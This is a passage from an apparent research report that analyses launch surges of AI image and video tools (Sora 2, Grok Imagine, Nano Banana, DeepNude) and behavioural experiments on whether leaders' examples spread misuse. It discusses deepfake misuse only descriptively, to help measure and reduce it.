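The rules did not fully prevent misuse. Justine Ezarik, a YouTuber known as iJustine, let everyone use her likeness and added "so don't abuse it". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that other users quickly put her into sexually suggestive clips, some from an account that Sora later removed. Users also generated the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission during the invitation-only launch, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

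OpenAI changed its rules three times in three weeks. It had launched Sora with an opt-out policy for copyrighted characters, and *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* (Field, 2025) describes the videos of Nazi SpongeBobs and criminal Pikachus that appeared in the following days. On 3 October Altman promised copyright owners more control. Cartoon Brew reprints his explanation that OpenAI had discussed the issue at length before launch but could now "do more than just theorize". By 17 October the company had paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter complained (Fortune, 2025). On 20 October it announced stronger protections for performers in a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

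All this came from a fairly small group of users. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated 627,000 downloads in the first seven days, slightly more than the ChatGPT app had, according to BGR's *Sora Reaches 1M Downloads On iPhone Faster Than ChatGPT* (2025). Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, claimed a million in under five days, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. Either number is less than 1% of the number of people who made images with ChatGPT in that feature's first week. Invitations can reduce the volume of misuse by limiting the number of users, but they evidently didn't delay the first appearance of several kinds of misuse. In the post that announced the million downloads, Peebles also promised "fixes to overmoderation", so one OpenAI executive was telling users that the filters were too strict while others were negotiating to tighten them.

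Sora had dropped out of the hundred most popular iPhone apps in the US by January 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026), so any boost that Altman's face gave to demand in October had worn off by then. On 24 March OpenAI announced that Sora would close. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 26 April as the last day for the app and website and 24 September for outside developers' access. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to concentrate on fewer products, and a spokesperson gave similar reasons in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). AP (2026) recalled the alarm over deepfakes, but OpenAI did not cite misuse.

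### Grok Imagine, August 2025

The closest match to the winter surge is an earlier launch by the same company. On 2 August 2025, Musk invited X users to join a waiting list for Grok Imagine, xAI's new image and video generator, as LatestLY's *Grok Imagine* (2025) reported. xAI released it two days later. According to a request for an investigation by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and allied groups, users could animate a picture with one of four options, including one labelled "Spicy", which an xAI employee had advertised as a mode that "can do nudity" in a post he later deleted. OECD's *xAI's Grok Imagine Sparks Controversy with Adult Content Generation Feature* (2025), an incident database entry dated 5 August, already mentions deepfakes of celebrities and apparently insufficient safeguards.

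Musk supplied the volume figures himself. On 6 August he said that use was growing by about 50% a day and called it "Hyperviral", according to LatestLY's *Grok Imagine Usage Growing Around 50% per Day* (2025). The Story Mug's *Grok Imagine Surges To 44 Million Daily Creations* (2025) repeats his totals of 22 million images on 7 August and 44 million on 8 August. At 50% growth, the 8 August total would have been 33 million. Çıtak's *xAI Grok Imagine is now free for all users* (2025) reports that xAI had by then opened the tool to people who don't pay, and these new users may explain the other 11 million images. As with ChatGPT, the steepest growth coincided with wider access.

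Musk's posts may have mattered less here than the tool's menu, which included a button labelled "Spicy". Everyone who opens the tool can see from that label that the company expects sexual requests, even if they have never read Musk's posts. If a sense of permission affects what people request at all, a built-in option ought to convey it more clearly than a joke.

Nobody has published a count of the sexualised images of real people that Grok Imagine made that August, or of those Grok made in August 2024, when Musk was already promoting its uncensored pictures and calling it the "most fun AI in the world" (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X's chatbot*). The lack of counts does not show that his earlier promotions were harmless and that only the bikini picture did damage. Researchers could count the winter's images because Grok posted them in public replies. In the 30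 days to late January 2026, Grok Imagine made 5.5 billion images, according to Blockchain News (2026). If that is right, it averaged about 183 million a day, roughly 300 times the public Grok account's daily peak, and researchers could inspect almost none of them.

### Surges without a leading executive

Google launched the image editor Nano Banana in its Gemini app on 26 August 2025. In the first nine days, users edited more than 200 million images, and over 10 million of those users were new to the app, according to 9to5Google (2025). 9to5Google's *Google Gemini is the top free iPhone app* reported totals of 500 million images and 23 million new users by 9 September. The average therefore rose from about 22 million images a day in the first nine days to about 60 million in the next five.

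Josh Woodward, the executive who announced these totals, does not seem to have set the trend. Nano Banana was most famous for making images of people as plastic figurines. In Business Insider's *Google Gemini exec says Nano Banana made its app a hit*, Woodward says this use started with an influencer in Thailand and spread to Vietnam and Indonesia. Google (2025) also mentions brands and public figures among the enthusiasts in India. So many people endorsed Nano Banana, but few of them had any say over Google's rules.

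Google reacted much as OpenAI had. On 11 September Woodward warned of "temporary limits" to cope with the demand, according to *Here’s why usage of Gemini’s Nano Banana image editor is growing*. But demand continued. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, put the total at more than 50 billion images by May 2026. That averages 180 to 200 million a day since launch, about three times the rate in the second week of the craze.

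DeepNude, by contrast, had no respectable use. Its anonymous makers released the app, which turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, in March 2019, according to Synced's *DeepFake Nudie App Goes Viral, Then Shuts Down* (2019). Hardly anyone noticed it for three months. The makers had expected only "a few sales every month", according to their statement, which The Quint reproduces. The News Minute's *DeepNude app, which created fake nude pics of women, pulled down* describes how the technology site Motherboard exposed the app on 26 June, other outlets followed, and so many people tried to download it that the app's website crashed. The makers at first talked of reinforcing their servers. Cole's *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline* (2019) reports that they withdrew the app the next day, citing both the traffic and the likelihood of misuse.

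DeepNude is the best evidence that misuse can surge without anyone's approval. Hostile coverage drew many people to the site simply by making them aware of it. Because the app did nothing but undress people, close to 100% of its use was misuse, and any rise in use was a rise in misuse. The size of the jump is unknown, because some visitors must have been just curious and the makers, under attack, had reason to play down their earlier sales. *Seeing Through Poor Uses of AI* puts downloads at more than 500,000, but that number seems to come from a hypothetical in the makers' statement, which said that misuse becomes too likely "if 500,000 people use it".

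People continued to use DeepNude after it was withdrawn from sale. AFP's *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) reported a warning from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a group that campaigns against image abuse, that existing copies would still do harm. In July, Poynter (2019) described a 27-year-old woman in Singapore who had found a fake nude of herself on a sex forum, and noted that the code was still available online. Unlike the maker of a downloadable app, a company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone who uses it there.

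### The launches side by side

| Launch | Who promoted it, and how | Filters | Volume before | Volume after | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude, March 2019 | Critical press reports on 26 June | None; free version added a watermark | "A few sales every month", by the makers' account | Site overwhelmed; no reliable count | Withdrew the app on 27 June |
| ChatGPT images, 25 March 2025 | A user's family portrait, then Altman's profile picture | Refused living artists' styles, allowed studio styles | No image count published | 700 million images in the first week | Usage limits; delay for free users |
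| Grok Imagine, 4 August 2025 | Musk's posts and a "Spicy" option | Weak; allowed nudity | 22 million images on 7 August | 44 million on 8 August | Opened it to free users |
| Nano Banana, 26 August 2025 | Influencers, brands and ordinary users | No refusal rate published | 22 million images a day to 4 September | 60 million a day to 9 September | Warned of temporary limits |
| Sora 2, 30 September 2025 | Altman opened his likeness to all | Required consent for likenesses, with gaps | New app | 627,000 downloads in seven days | Tightened rules; closed the app in 2026 |

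There are no measurements of misuse for any of these launches. The volumes aren't comparable either, because some count images and others count downloads, and some are rising trends while others are totals for a single week.

A surge does not need an executive's endorsement. Nano Banana and DeepNude surged without one, and the Ghibli trend was under way before Altman joined it. The comparison also suggests that the content of an example matters, at least when users can apply it to other people. Copying Altman's portrait with a stranger's photograph produced a cartoon, while copying Musk's bikini picture in the same way produced a nonconsensual sexualised image. No launch in the table pairs a leader's risqué example with strong filters, or a leader's harmless example with no filters, so we cannot tell how much of the harm came from the example and how much from weak or missing filters.

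The launches of 2026 don't fill these gaps. xAI released Grok Imagine 1.0, a video generator built into X, but *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* compares its price and speed with its rivals' and doesn't count requests. The year's anime craze around the football World Cup wasn't tied to one company. *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition*, a study of the craze, found 193 mentions of AI tools in captions and hashtags, only 37 of them for Seedance, the most popular tool. An endorsement of one product can feed a trend that people then follow using another, and that use wouldn't appear in the endorser's own logs.

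Surges are also getting harder to see in total volume. By September 2026, ChatGPT was producing about 430 million images a day. A craze as big as the Ghibli week would raise that daily total by less than a quarter.

### Use counted, misuse uncounted

Companies could measure misuse in these surges. Tucker-Ray and colleagues at Google analysed 2.1 million Nano Banana conversations from early 2026 without reading any of them. They used a language model to sort the conversations and label each one on 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wanted to change the background or include a person. They then added enough random noise to the totals to protect every conversation, a technique called differential privacy. They found that nearly 80% of the viral and social conversations involved people, while jokes and meme formats were rare.

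None of the questions concerned misuse, and the sampling would have hidden much of it anyway. The researchers kept recreational conversations only if they matched trends already known from the press and social media, and dropped any cluster of fewer than 50 conversations. These filters suit a study of popular uses. To estimate the misuse share m, researchers could add a yes-or-no question about whether the user wanted a sexualised picture of a real person, and apply it to an unfiltered sample. Doing this before and after an executive's post would show whether m had changed.

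OpenAI publishes one figure related to misuse, the number of reports it makes to the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation. It filed 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, which included the ChatGPT image launch, up from 947 a year earlier, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). That is a 79-fold rise. Weekly users roughly quadrupled over a similar period, so reports per user rose about twentyfold. OpenAI attributes the increase partly to more staff and systems for reviewing reports, and partly to new features that let people upload images, so it does not show a twentyfold rise in misuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. Neither half-year's figure separates image generation from other uses of ChatGPT.

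The distinction between misuse load and misuse share matters most when a leader endorses something harmless. Suppose a hypothetical tool receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1%, or 100,000, are attempts at misuse. The chief executive posts a cartoon of her dog, and requests triple to 30 million. Most of the new users want cartoons, so only 0.2% of the additional 20 million requests, or 40,000, are attempts at misuse. The misuse share falls from 1% to 0.47%, but the misuse load rises by 40%, to 140,000 requests a day.

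More generally, if total requests grow g-fold, the number of bad requests falls only if their share drops below 1/g of its old value. Newcomers can't reduce that number, so existing misusers would have to make fewer bad requests. Usage limits introduced for other reasons could have this effect. OpenAI planned to limit free users to three images a day to reduce the load on its chips, which would also have capped how many images each of them could misuse. Without some such limit, a harmless endorsement will tend to increase harm somewhat, even as the company's misuse percentage falls.

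### Famous launches as a biased sample

Every launch in the table was included because it became famous, which distorts the comparison in more than one direction. Suppose that companies launch 200 features, of which 100 are appealing enough to go viral without an endorsement and 100 are dull. Executives endorse half of each group, and an endorsement always makes a dull feature go viral. All 100 endorsed features then go viral, compared with 50 of the 100 others, so endorsement doubles the chance of going viral.

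An observer who sees only the 150 surges would not discover this. All 50 of the unendorsed features are appealing, but only half of the endorsed ones are. If appealing features draw more people, the unendorsed surges will be larger on average, and endorsement will seem to have no effect or a negative one. Nano Banana's enormous numbers may be an example, since it would have had to be unusually appealing to become famous without an endorsement from someone like Musk or Altman.

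Leaders also tend to promote what is already popular, as Altman did with the Ghibli portraits. This distorts the comparison in the opposite direction, because the endorsement then coincides with a surge it did not cause. Five launches are too few to tell which distortion is larger.

The same problem affects forecasts of demand. OpenAI said that demand for ChatGPT images exceeded its high expectations, DeepNude's makers said that they had "greatly underestimated" demand for their app, and Google had to consider limits in a hurry. These cases don't show that companies habitually underestimate demand, because a launch that draws the expected number of users rarely makes the news, so the famous launches will mostly be ones for which the forecast was too low.

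The remedy is to start with the endorsements instead of the surges, by listing every post in which an executive shows off a feature, including those that were not followed by a surge, and comparing requests in the days before and after each. Some posts would be easy to trace. On 2 April 2025, Altman shared a picture of himself as a cricketer in an India jersey, along with the exact prompt he had used, NDTV (2025) reported. OpenAI could compare how many people asked ChatGPT for a cricketer in anime style on 1 April and on 3 April.

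## Experiments on whether people copy leaders and take their conduct as permission

Comparing requests before and after an executive's post leaves the cause uncertain, because executives often post about things that are already catching on. In an experiment, researchers choose at random who sees an example, so any later difference between the groups must come from the example or from chance. None of the experiments below involved an AI tool. They tested whether people cheated, shared money, donated or wrote abuse after someone else set an example, and some separated ways an example can influence people that occur together in real launches.

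### A leader's example in small groups

Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, put 96 students at the University of Erfurt into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to keep and how many to pay into a common pot. Student i earned

πᵢ = 20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

where g is a student's contribution. A token in the pot was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the student who gave it. Everyone did best if all four gave everything, yet each student could gain by giving nothing. In half of the groups, one randomly chosen student contributed first, and the other three saw the amount before they decided. The researchers also paid students for guessing correctly what the others would give.

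Students who made the same guess about what the others would give gave the same amount themselves, whether or not their group had a leader. So the leader's example worked by changing what followers expected of one another. An extra token from the leader raised followers' expectations by 0.37 tokens, while an extra token from the other followers in the previous round raised them by 0.52.

These estimates imply that a leader's bad example can keep reducing what followers give after the leader's own behaviour has returned to normal. Suppose a leader gives ten tokens fewer than usual in one round and then returns to normal. Each follower gives about 3.4 tokens fewer in that round. They give 1.9 fewer in the next round, because they have just seen each other give less, and 1.1 fewer in the one after that. Over all later rounds, the reductions add up to about 4.4 tokens, more than in the first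 round. On a platform where users see each other's requests, a leader who deletes a post or issues a warning may therefore undo only part of the post's effect.

Groups with a leader did not give more on average than groups without one (9.64 tokens against 10.24, a difference well within chance). Giving depended on the leader's example, and the effect of good examples faded because followers gave about 1.6 tokens less than the leader, who then gave less too. Gächter and Renner (2018) published the work in a journal as *Leaders as role models and 'belief managers' in social dilemmas*.

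The 2014 version opens with a remark by Lawrence Weinbach, then head of the computer company Unisys, that once a chief executive crosses the line, "people think it's okay to go over the line themselves". The experiment tests only part of this claim, because its leaders were anonymous, had no power over anyone, and never heard themselves called leaders. Gächter and Renner deliberately removed status to isolate the effect of going first, so their results don't include any additional effect of Musk's fame or his control of X.

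d'Adda, Darai and colleagues (2017), in *Do leaders affect ethical conduct?*, came closer to a company. They set up small laboratory firms and assigned the leaders at random, after a preliminary stage that showed which of them had probably acted dishonestly. Those leaders were more likely to use the means available to them to encourage dishonesty, and their firms were more likely to misreport. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, in which the firms did not compete directly.

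Random assignment rules out one explanation, that dishonest people seek out dishonest bosses. It doesn't isolate the effect of the leader's example, however, because the dishonest leaders also encouraged cheating in other ways. The effects of Musk's posts and Grok's weak filters are hard to separate for much the same reason. The followers also belonged to the leader's own firm, so the result bears more directly on how a company's staff treat its safeguards than on what its users ask for.

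### Cheating in front of insiders and outsiders

*Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2009) tested what people do after they watch someone cheat. The experimenters gave 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University $10 each and a sheet of 20 number puzzles. The students could keep 50 cents for every puzzle they solved in five minutes, which was too little time for anyone to finish. In one condition, the experimenter checked the answers. In the other three, the students counted their own answers, shredded the sheet and paid themselves, so they could cheat without being caught.

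In two of those three conditions, an actor stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything, and left with the full $10. He wore either a plain T-shirt, which let him pass as a fellow student, or a University of Pittsburgh T-shirt, which marked him as an outsider. Compared with students who saw no actor, those who saw the apparent insider cheat claimed more puzzles and those who saw the outsider claimed fewer. Nine of the 37 students who saw the insider copied him by claiming all 20 puzzles, compared with one of the 28 who saw the outsider.

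Permission can mean that an act is acceptable or that nobody will punish it, and the T-shirt comparison separates the two. Both groups saw someone cheat without being punished, so a lower fear of punishment can't explain why one group cheated more. If the result is sound, the same post by an executive could increase misuse among his admirers and reduce it among people who dislike him, so total misuse would depend on which of them saw it.

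A second experiment, with 92 students, fits less well with the idea that people take a leader's conduct as permission. This time the actor asked aloud, "So, is it OK to cheat?" and the experimenter replied, "You can do whatever you want." Students who heard this exchange cheated less than students who didn't. Gino and colleagues concluded that talk of cheating had reminded the students of their own standards. But cheating also didn't increase when the person in charge declined to forbid it. A leader who only tolerates misuse may give less permission than one who joins in.

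Both experiments were small. In the first, the share of students who copied the actor exactly was 6.8 times as high for the insider as for the outsider, but a standard 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.9 to 51, because only one student who saw the outsider copied the actor exactly. Students sat in rooms of about twelve and everyone in a room saw the same performance, so the experiment effectively compared about six rooms. The second experiment used six rooms for three conditions.

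Nobody can check the data, either. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #135* (2023), a web page where Gino's co-authors disclose the source of the paper's data, Ayal and Ariely both say that they never had the raw data and that none are available for reproducing the results. Ayal says that Gino was involved in collecting the data, and Ariely says he does not know whether she was.

This matters because Gino's later work is disputed. In *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, Simmons (2024) writes that he and his colleagues at Data Colada, a blog that examines published research, alerted Harvard to evidence of fraud in four studies Gino had co-authored. Harvard's investigation report later allowed them to compare the posted dataset for one of these studies with an earlier version from Gino's survey account.

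Gino denies the allegations. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked the judge to reconsider his ruling on one claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). The papers at issue date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, so they do not include the 2009 experiments. Because the 2009 experiments are unverified, little should rest on them alone.

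Ayal defends the main finding by listing similar results from other researchers. The closest is a 2022 study by Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall. He says it found that immoral behaviour by a member of people's own group licensed more of it, unless it was too extreme, while the same behaviour by an outsider made people behave better. The exception for extreme behaviour suggests that people could take a mildly risqué joke as permission more readily than an outrageous one.

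Ayal also cites Aksoy and Palma (2019), who found more cheating when members of a person's own group were watching than when outsiders were. That study varied who was watching rather than whose cheating people saw, so it is better evidence that groups matter than that cheating spreads. His third example is a 1990 littering experiment by Cialdini and colleagues. In a clean place, people who saw someone drop litter littered less than people who saw nobody, while in a dirty place they littered more. (The 2009 paper reports this result backwards.) By analogy, a leader's joke might do more harm once a feed is full of abusive edits, as X's was by 31 December.

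### Separating private opinion from public permission

The best evidence that people take a leader's conduct as permission comes from *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020). It examines whether Donald Trump's rise made Americans more hostile to immigrants or only made hostile people more willing to show it. Both changes would increase hostile behaviour in public, so counting that behaviour can't distinguish them.

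Between August and October 2018, the researchers recruited about 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area through an online survey company. Everyone read three facts about the area, one of which was about the 2016 election. Some read that Trump had won the metropolitan area, and the others read that Hillary Clinton had won the county. Both were true, so the researchers could give people either impression of local opinion without deceiving them.

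The researchers then offered each participant a cash bonus for authorising them to donate to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. Refusing meant giving up money, so the choice is more informative than a survey answer. All participants learned that the decisions would appear on a website for participants from their area. The researchers promised half of them anonymity and led the other half to expect that people could identify them.

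The two random choices produce four groups, and the two explanations predict different patterns:

| What news of Trump's local victory changes | Donations in private | Donations in public |
|---|---|---|
| People's opinion of immigrants | Rise | Rise |
| What people think they may show to others | No change | Rise |

Among people who read that Clinton had won, those who expected others to learn of their choice were significantly less likely to accept the bonus than those who were anonymous. They gave up money to avoid looking xenophobic. Among people who read that Trump had won, this gap disappeared because more people accepted in public, while the private rate did not change. This group also gave higher estimates of how popular xenophobic views were locally, and those estimates affected donations in public but not in private. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, in the weeks around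 the 2016 election, found a similar gap that closed in the same way.

To study people who might object, a second experiment had about 1,800 Democrats each divide $2 between themselves and someone who had donated to the anti-immigration organisation. They gave similar amounts in three of the four situations, and significantly more in the fourth, when the donation had been public and Trump had won the donor's area. Bursztyn and colleagues attribute this to onlookers inferring that, where xenophobia is popular, a public donor may only be going along with the neighbours. If the same holds on X, seeing many abusive requests could make bystanders slower to condemn each one, even if they dislike it as much as before.

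The signal in this experiment was an election, which shows what many people think, whereas an executive's joke shows what one person thinks, although its likes also show how many others approve. Natural experiments would be needed to test how far the finding extends to real political speech.

Grok allows a similar comparison, because people can make requests publicly by tagging it on X or privately on its website. Requests to undress strangers should have risen in both places if Musk's bikini picture mainly showed people what to ask for, but more in public if it mainly implied that others would not mind. An analyst would need to exclude requests made through the "edit image" button, which led to the website.

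The same reasoning suggests that permission matters less for a tool like ChatGPT, where people make requests in private, because the norms that Bursztyn and colleagues study govern what people do in front of others. An executive's attitude could still affect whether a user expects the company to suspend him.

### A celebrity's own words and a celebrity's audience

An executive's post may spread because he wrote it or because he has a large audience. *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) separated these two effects in a nationwide Twitter campaign for vaccination in Indonesia. The sample included more than 7.8 million users, according to *Celebrity Twitter endorsement for an immunization public health campaign in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

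People were 72% more likely to pass on or like a celebrity's message than a similar message without a celebrity's backing. About 66% of that advantage came from the celebrity being the author, and the rest came from the celebrity passing on someone else's words. If the two effects add, a message that would get 100 responses without a celebrity gets about 124 when a celebrity passes it on and 172 when the celebrity writes it. More people should then imitate an executive who makes his own picture with a new tool than one who reposts a customer's.

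Audience size could still matter far more. If an executive has a thousand times as many followers as an ordinary user, and each follower is 1.72 times as likely to respond, nearly all of his extra influence comes from having more followers. Celebrities with as many followers could then produce almost as large a surge in demand, unless people take the executive's example as stronger permission because he controls the rules. The Indonesian experiment can't test that possibility, because its celebrities did not set the rules for vaccination.

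Users were also 27% less likely to retweet messages that cited an outside medical source. Similarly, if a company answers an executive's joke with a safety notice that cites sources, the notice may spread less widely than the joke.

Retweets and likes don't show whether the campaign increased vaccination. In phone surveys, people randomly exposed to the messages held fewer false beliefs and reported more vaccination among their friends. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since the vaccination result relies on people's reports about others. Vaccination also takes more effort than asking Grok for an edit, so people may act more readily on an endorsement of an AI feature.

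### Ordinary people and online abuse

An executive's example can draw many more people into misusing a tool only if misuse isn't limited to a few committed abusers. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) tested whether trolling, meaning deliberately disruptive or abusive posting, is limited in this way. They simulated an online discussion and varied participants' moods and whether the existing comments included troll posts. A bad mood and existing troll posts each raised the probability that a participant would troll, and together they doubled it. In records from a large news site, mood and the surrounding discussion explained trolling better than a user's own history did.

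The Grok data fit this view fairly well. Users who appeared only once account for about 44% of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed. Some of them may have made other requests that Grok refused or that the sample missed, but the pattern is still consistent with many people trying something once because they had just seen it done.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the bad example came from other commenters, not a leader. The result supports the idea that people learn how to misbehave from other users and take their conduct as permission. An executive may start this process without remaining the main influence. The doubling in trolling came from a bad mood and abusive posts together, so a feed of abusive posts would have a smaller effect on people in a good mood.

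### From laboratory effects to forecasts of volume

Most of these experiments suggest that a visible example makes similar behaviour more common, especially when it comes from someone people identify with or suggests that others approve. The result on public donations firmly supports the idea that people take an example as permission. Everyone received the same offer and nobody needed to learn how to accept it, so instruction can't explain the result. It is reasonable to expect a risqué example from an executive to increase misuse.

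It would be a mistake to multiply a company's expected misuse load by two because trolling doubled in an experiment. The experiments measure how likely a person is to misbehave when given a chance, which resembles the misuse share m. They fix the number of people and the number of chances each one gets, while a real endorsement can also raise N and r. They also show the example to everyone in the relevant group. If a fraction e of users see an executive's post and it multiplies misuse among them by k, then misuse across all users grows by a factor of

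1 + e(k − 1)

If 10% of people see the post (e = 10%) and seeing it doubles their misuse (k = 2), total misuse rises by a factor of only 1.1. This assumes that the people who see the post were not already more inclined to misuse the tool than everyone else, which may be false for the fans of a provocative executive.

Differing base rates also make it hard to apply the puzzle experiments to AI tools. Cheating was common in those experiments, while the misuse share of an AI tool may be 1% or less. A behaviour that half of people already show can at most double, but one that 1% show could in principle grow a hundredfold. If everyone has some inclination to misbehave and acts on it once it passes a threshold, the effect of an example that raises everyone's inclination equally depends heavily on how many people were already near the threshold.

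The table shows how a push that raises misbehaviour from 30% to 50% in a hypothetical laboratory experiment would affect rarer behaviour. The second column assumes that inclinations follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the third assumes a logistic distribution, which looks similar but has somewhat more people at the extremes.

| Share before the example | Share after, normal | Share after, logistic |
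|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.51% | 0.23% |

The push is the same in every row, but the multiplier is 1.7 in the laboratory and between 2.3 and 5.1 in the last two rows. A study of a few dozen students can't show which column is right, because that depends on the most extreme people in a population of millions.

Misuse also differs from the acts studied in the laboratory. A student who overclaims takes a few dollars from a researcher, while a user who asks for a nonconsensual sexualised image wrongs a particular person. That should deter many people, but distance from the victim and an anonymous account may make the request easier. Most experiments also separate people who saw the example from those who did not, whereas on X each fulfilled request becomes an example for others. The laboratory figure therefore covers only the first step of a process that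 may continue for days.

A company could measure the effect on its own users more directly by showing half of a test group the executive's planned demonstration and the other half a neutral one, then counting how many people in each half ask for a sexualised edit of a real person. The company would set the system to refuse all these requests, so the test would produce no such images. If 1% of the neutral group asked, a test with about 2,300 people in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate in the other group.

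## Natural experiments with statements by leaders and celebrities

Researchers cannot assign a president's speeches at random, the way a company can randomly choose which test users see an executive's demonstration. They instead study the effects of speeches through natural experiments, which are real events that expose some people to a cause and not others. The exposed and unexposed groups usually differ in other ways too, so each result depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the speech.

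### Bolsonaro and social distancing

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Jair Bolsonaro, then president of Brazil, publicly dismissed the risks of the disease and advised against isolation. *More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2023) used location data from about 60 million mobile phones to compare places that strongly supported him with places that did not. Social distancing weakened in the pro-Bolsonaro places relative to the others, and card spending rose immediately. The results came mainly from places with more media access, active Twitter accounts or a larger share of evangelical Christians, an important group of Bolsonaro's voters.

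The comparison is a difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in pro-government places) − (change in other places)

The subtraction removes anything that affected the whole country equally, such as alarming news about infections. Its weakest assumption is that the two kinds of place would have changed in parallel if Bolsonaro had said nothing. An earlier version of *More than Words* found no significant gap before the event, which supports the assumption. But mayors allied with Bolsonaro could have relaxed local rules in the same week, which would have produced much the same phone data.

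The method also measures a gap between groups, not the effect on the whole country. Suppose half the population of each kind of place stays at home before the speech. Afterwards, the figure falls to 48% among supporters and rises to 52% among opponents, who react against the speech. The estimated effect is four percentage points, but if the groups are equally large, the total number of people at home has not changed. Misuse load depends on the total, so a company could not simply apply such an estimate to all its users.

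### Trump's tweets about Muslims

*From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Mueller and Schwarz, 2022) studies anti-Muslim hate crimes in the United States around Donald Trump's rise. Its first analysis compares counties. Twitter became popular at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007, and counties where followers of the festival joined Twitter that month still had more Twitter users years later. The analysis adjusts for where the festival's followers had joined earlier, because counties where people are interested in the festival may differ from others in other ways.

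After Trump's campaign began, hate crimes against Muslims rose more in counties with more Twitter users. The paper puts the difference at 32% for a one-standard-deviation difference in Twitter use, although the coefficients in its main table imply 23% to 30%. The extra rise appeared only in counties with at least one known hate group. The design assumes that counties whose residents joined Twitter during the festival had no other reason to react differently to the campaign. It measures the effect of Twitter use during the campaign, which is broader than the effect of Trump's tweets.

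The second analysis examines Trump's tweets about Muslims. Simply comparing days with and without these tweets would be misleading, because Trump might tweet about Muslims after a terrorist attack that also provokes hate crimes. Mueller and Schwarz therefore used the days he played golf to isolate the effect of the tweets. He probably played on 92 days in 2017, and on those days he sent about as many tweets as usual (7.3 compared with 7.1) but more than twice as many about Muslims (0.22 compared with 0.10). If golf affects hate crimes only through his tweets, any rise in hate crimes after golf days must come from the tweets.

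Hate crimes peaked two days after the tweets. The estimate based on Trump's golf days implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in his tweets about Muslims would raise the number of anti-Muslim hate crimes from one to about two a day, compared with 1.05 for the simple correlation. Mueller and Schwarz suggest that Trump may have tweeted about Muslims when hostility was otherwise low, which would make the simple correlation understate the effect. But the golf method divides the rise in crime by a small rise in tweets, so it magnifies any other difference between golf days and ordinary ones. Public holidays could be one such difference, since the main analysis adjusts for the day of the week and the month but not for holidays. Mueller and Schwarz call this part of their work "suggestive".

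Trump's followers reacted faster on Twitter than offline. In a sample of about 630,000 of them, the same increase in his tweets more than doubled retweets of his anti-Muslim messages on the same day. The followers' own new messages about Muslims rose by 33%, and their use of two anti-Muslim hashtags rose by 75%. Mentions of Muslims on cable news also nearly doubled, so television may have caused some of the later crimes. A forecaster can count that coverage as part of the effect of a leader's statement, but the coverage makes it harder to tell whether people were responding to the leader's permission or just to the attention.

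Trump's tweets about Muslims did not predict hate crimes from 2009 until he launched his campaign in June 2015. This suggests that hostile words from a famous person are not enough to increase hate crimes. His candidacy may have given his words more authority, but his audience and the political climate changed too.

### Searches and purchases after Trump praised hydroxychloroquine

On 19 March 2020, Trump praised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Niburski and Niburski (2020), in *Impact of Trump's Promotion of Unproven COVID-19 Treatments and Subsequent Internet Trends*, counted 65 mentions of four treatments in his briefings that March and April, and 11 tweets about them. Google searches for hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine peaked on the day of the first briefing. Searches for hydroxychloroquine peaked again on 4 April, when he retweeted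 claims that it worked. Niburski and Niburski also cite Liu and colleagues (2020), who found that searches increased after he tweeted about the drugs.

Niburski and Niburski had no comparison group except the days before, and they ran no statistical tests. Their weakest assumption is that searches would have stayed level without Trump. *Expert Credibility and Sentiment in Infodemiology of Hydroxychloroquine’s Efficacy on Cable News* shows how much publicity the drug already had. A conservative author tweeted about it on 9 March, Fox News discussed it on 16 and 18 March, and a reporter raised it at a White House briefing on 18 March, the day before Trump praised it. The second chloroquine peak, on 23 March, followed news that a man had died after taking a form of the chemical, so some of the searches came from people reading about his death.

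*Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic* found that unusual peaks in searches and in media coverage followed similar patterns over time. It modelled the relationship in both directions, because coverage can prompt searches and public interest can prompt coverage. *Search interest in alleged COVID-19 treatments over the pandemic period* found that interest in remdesivir also peaked early in 2020, although Trump mentioned it much less often. A drug could therefore attract a surge of searches without his repeated promotion.

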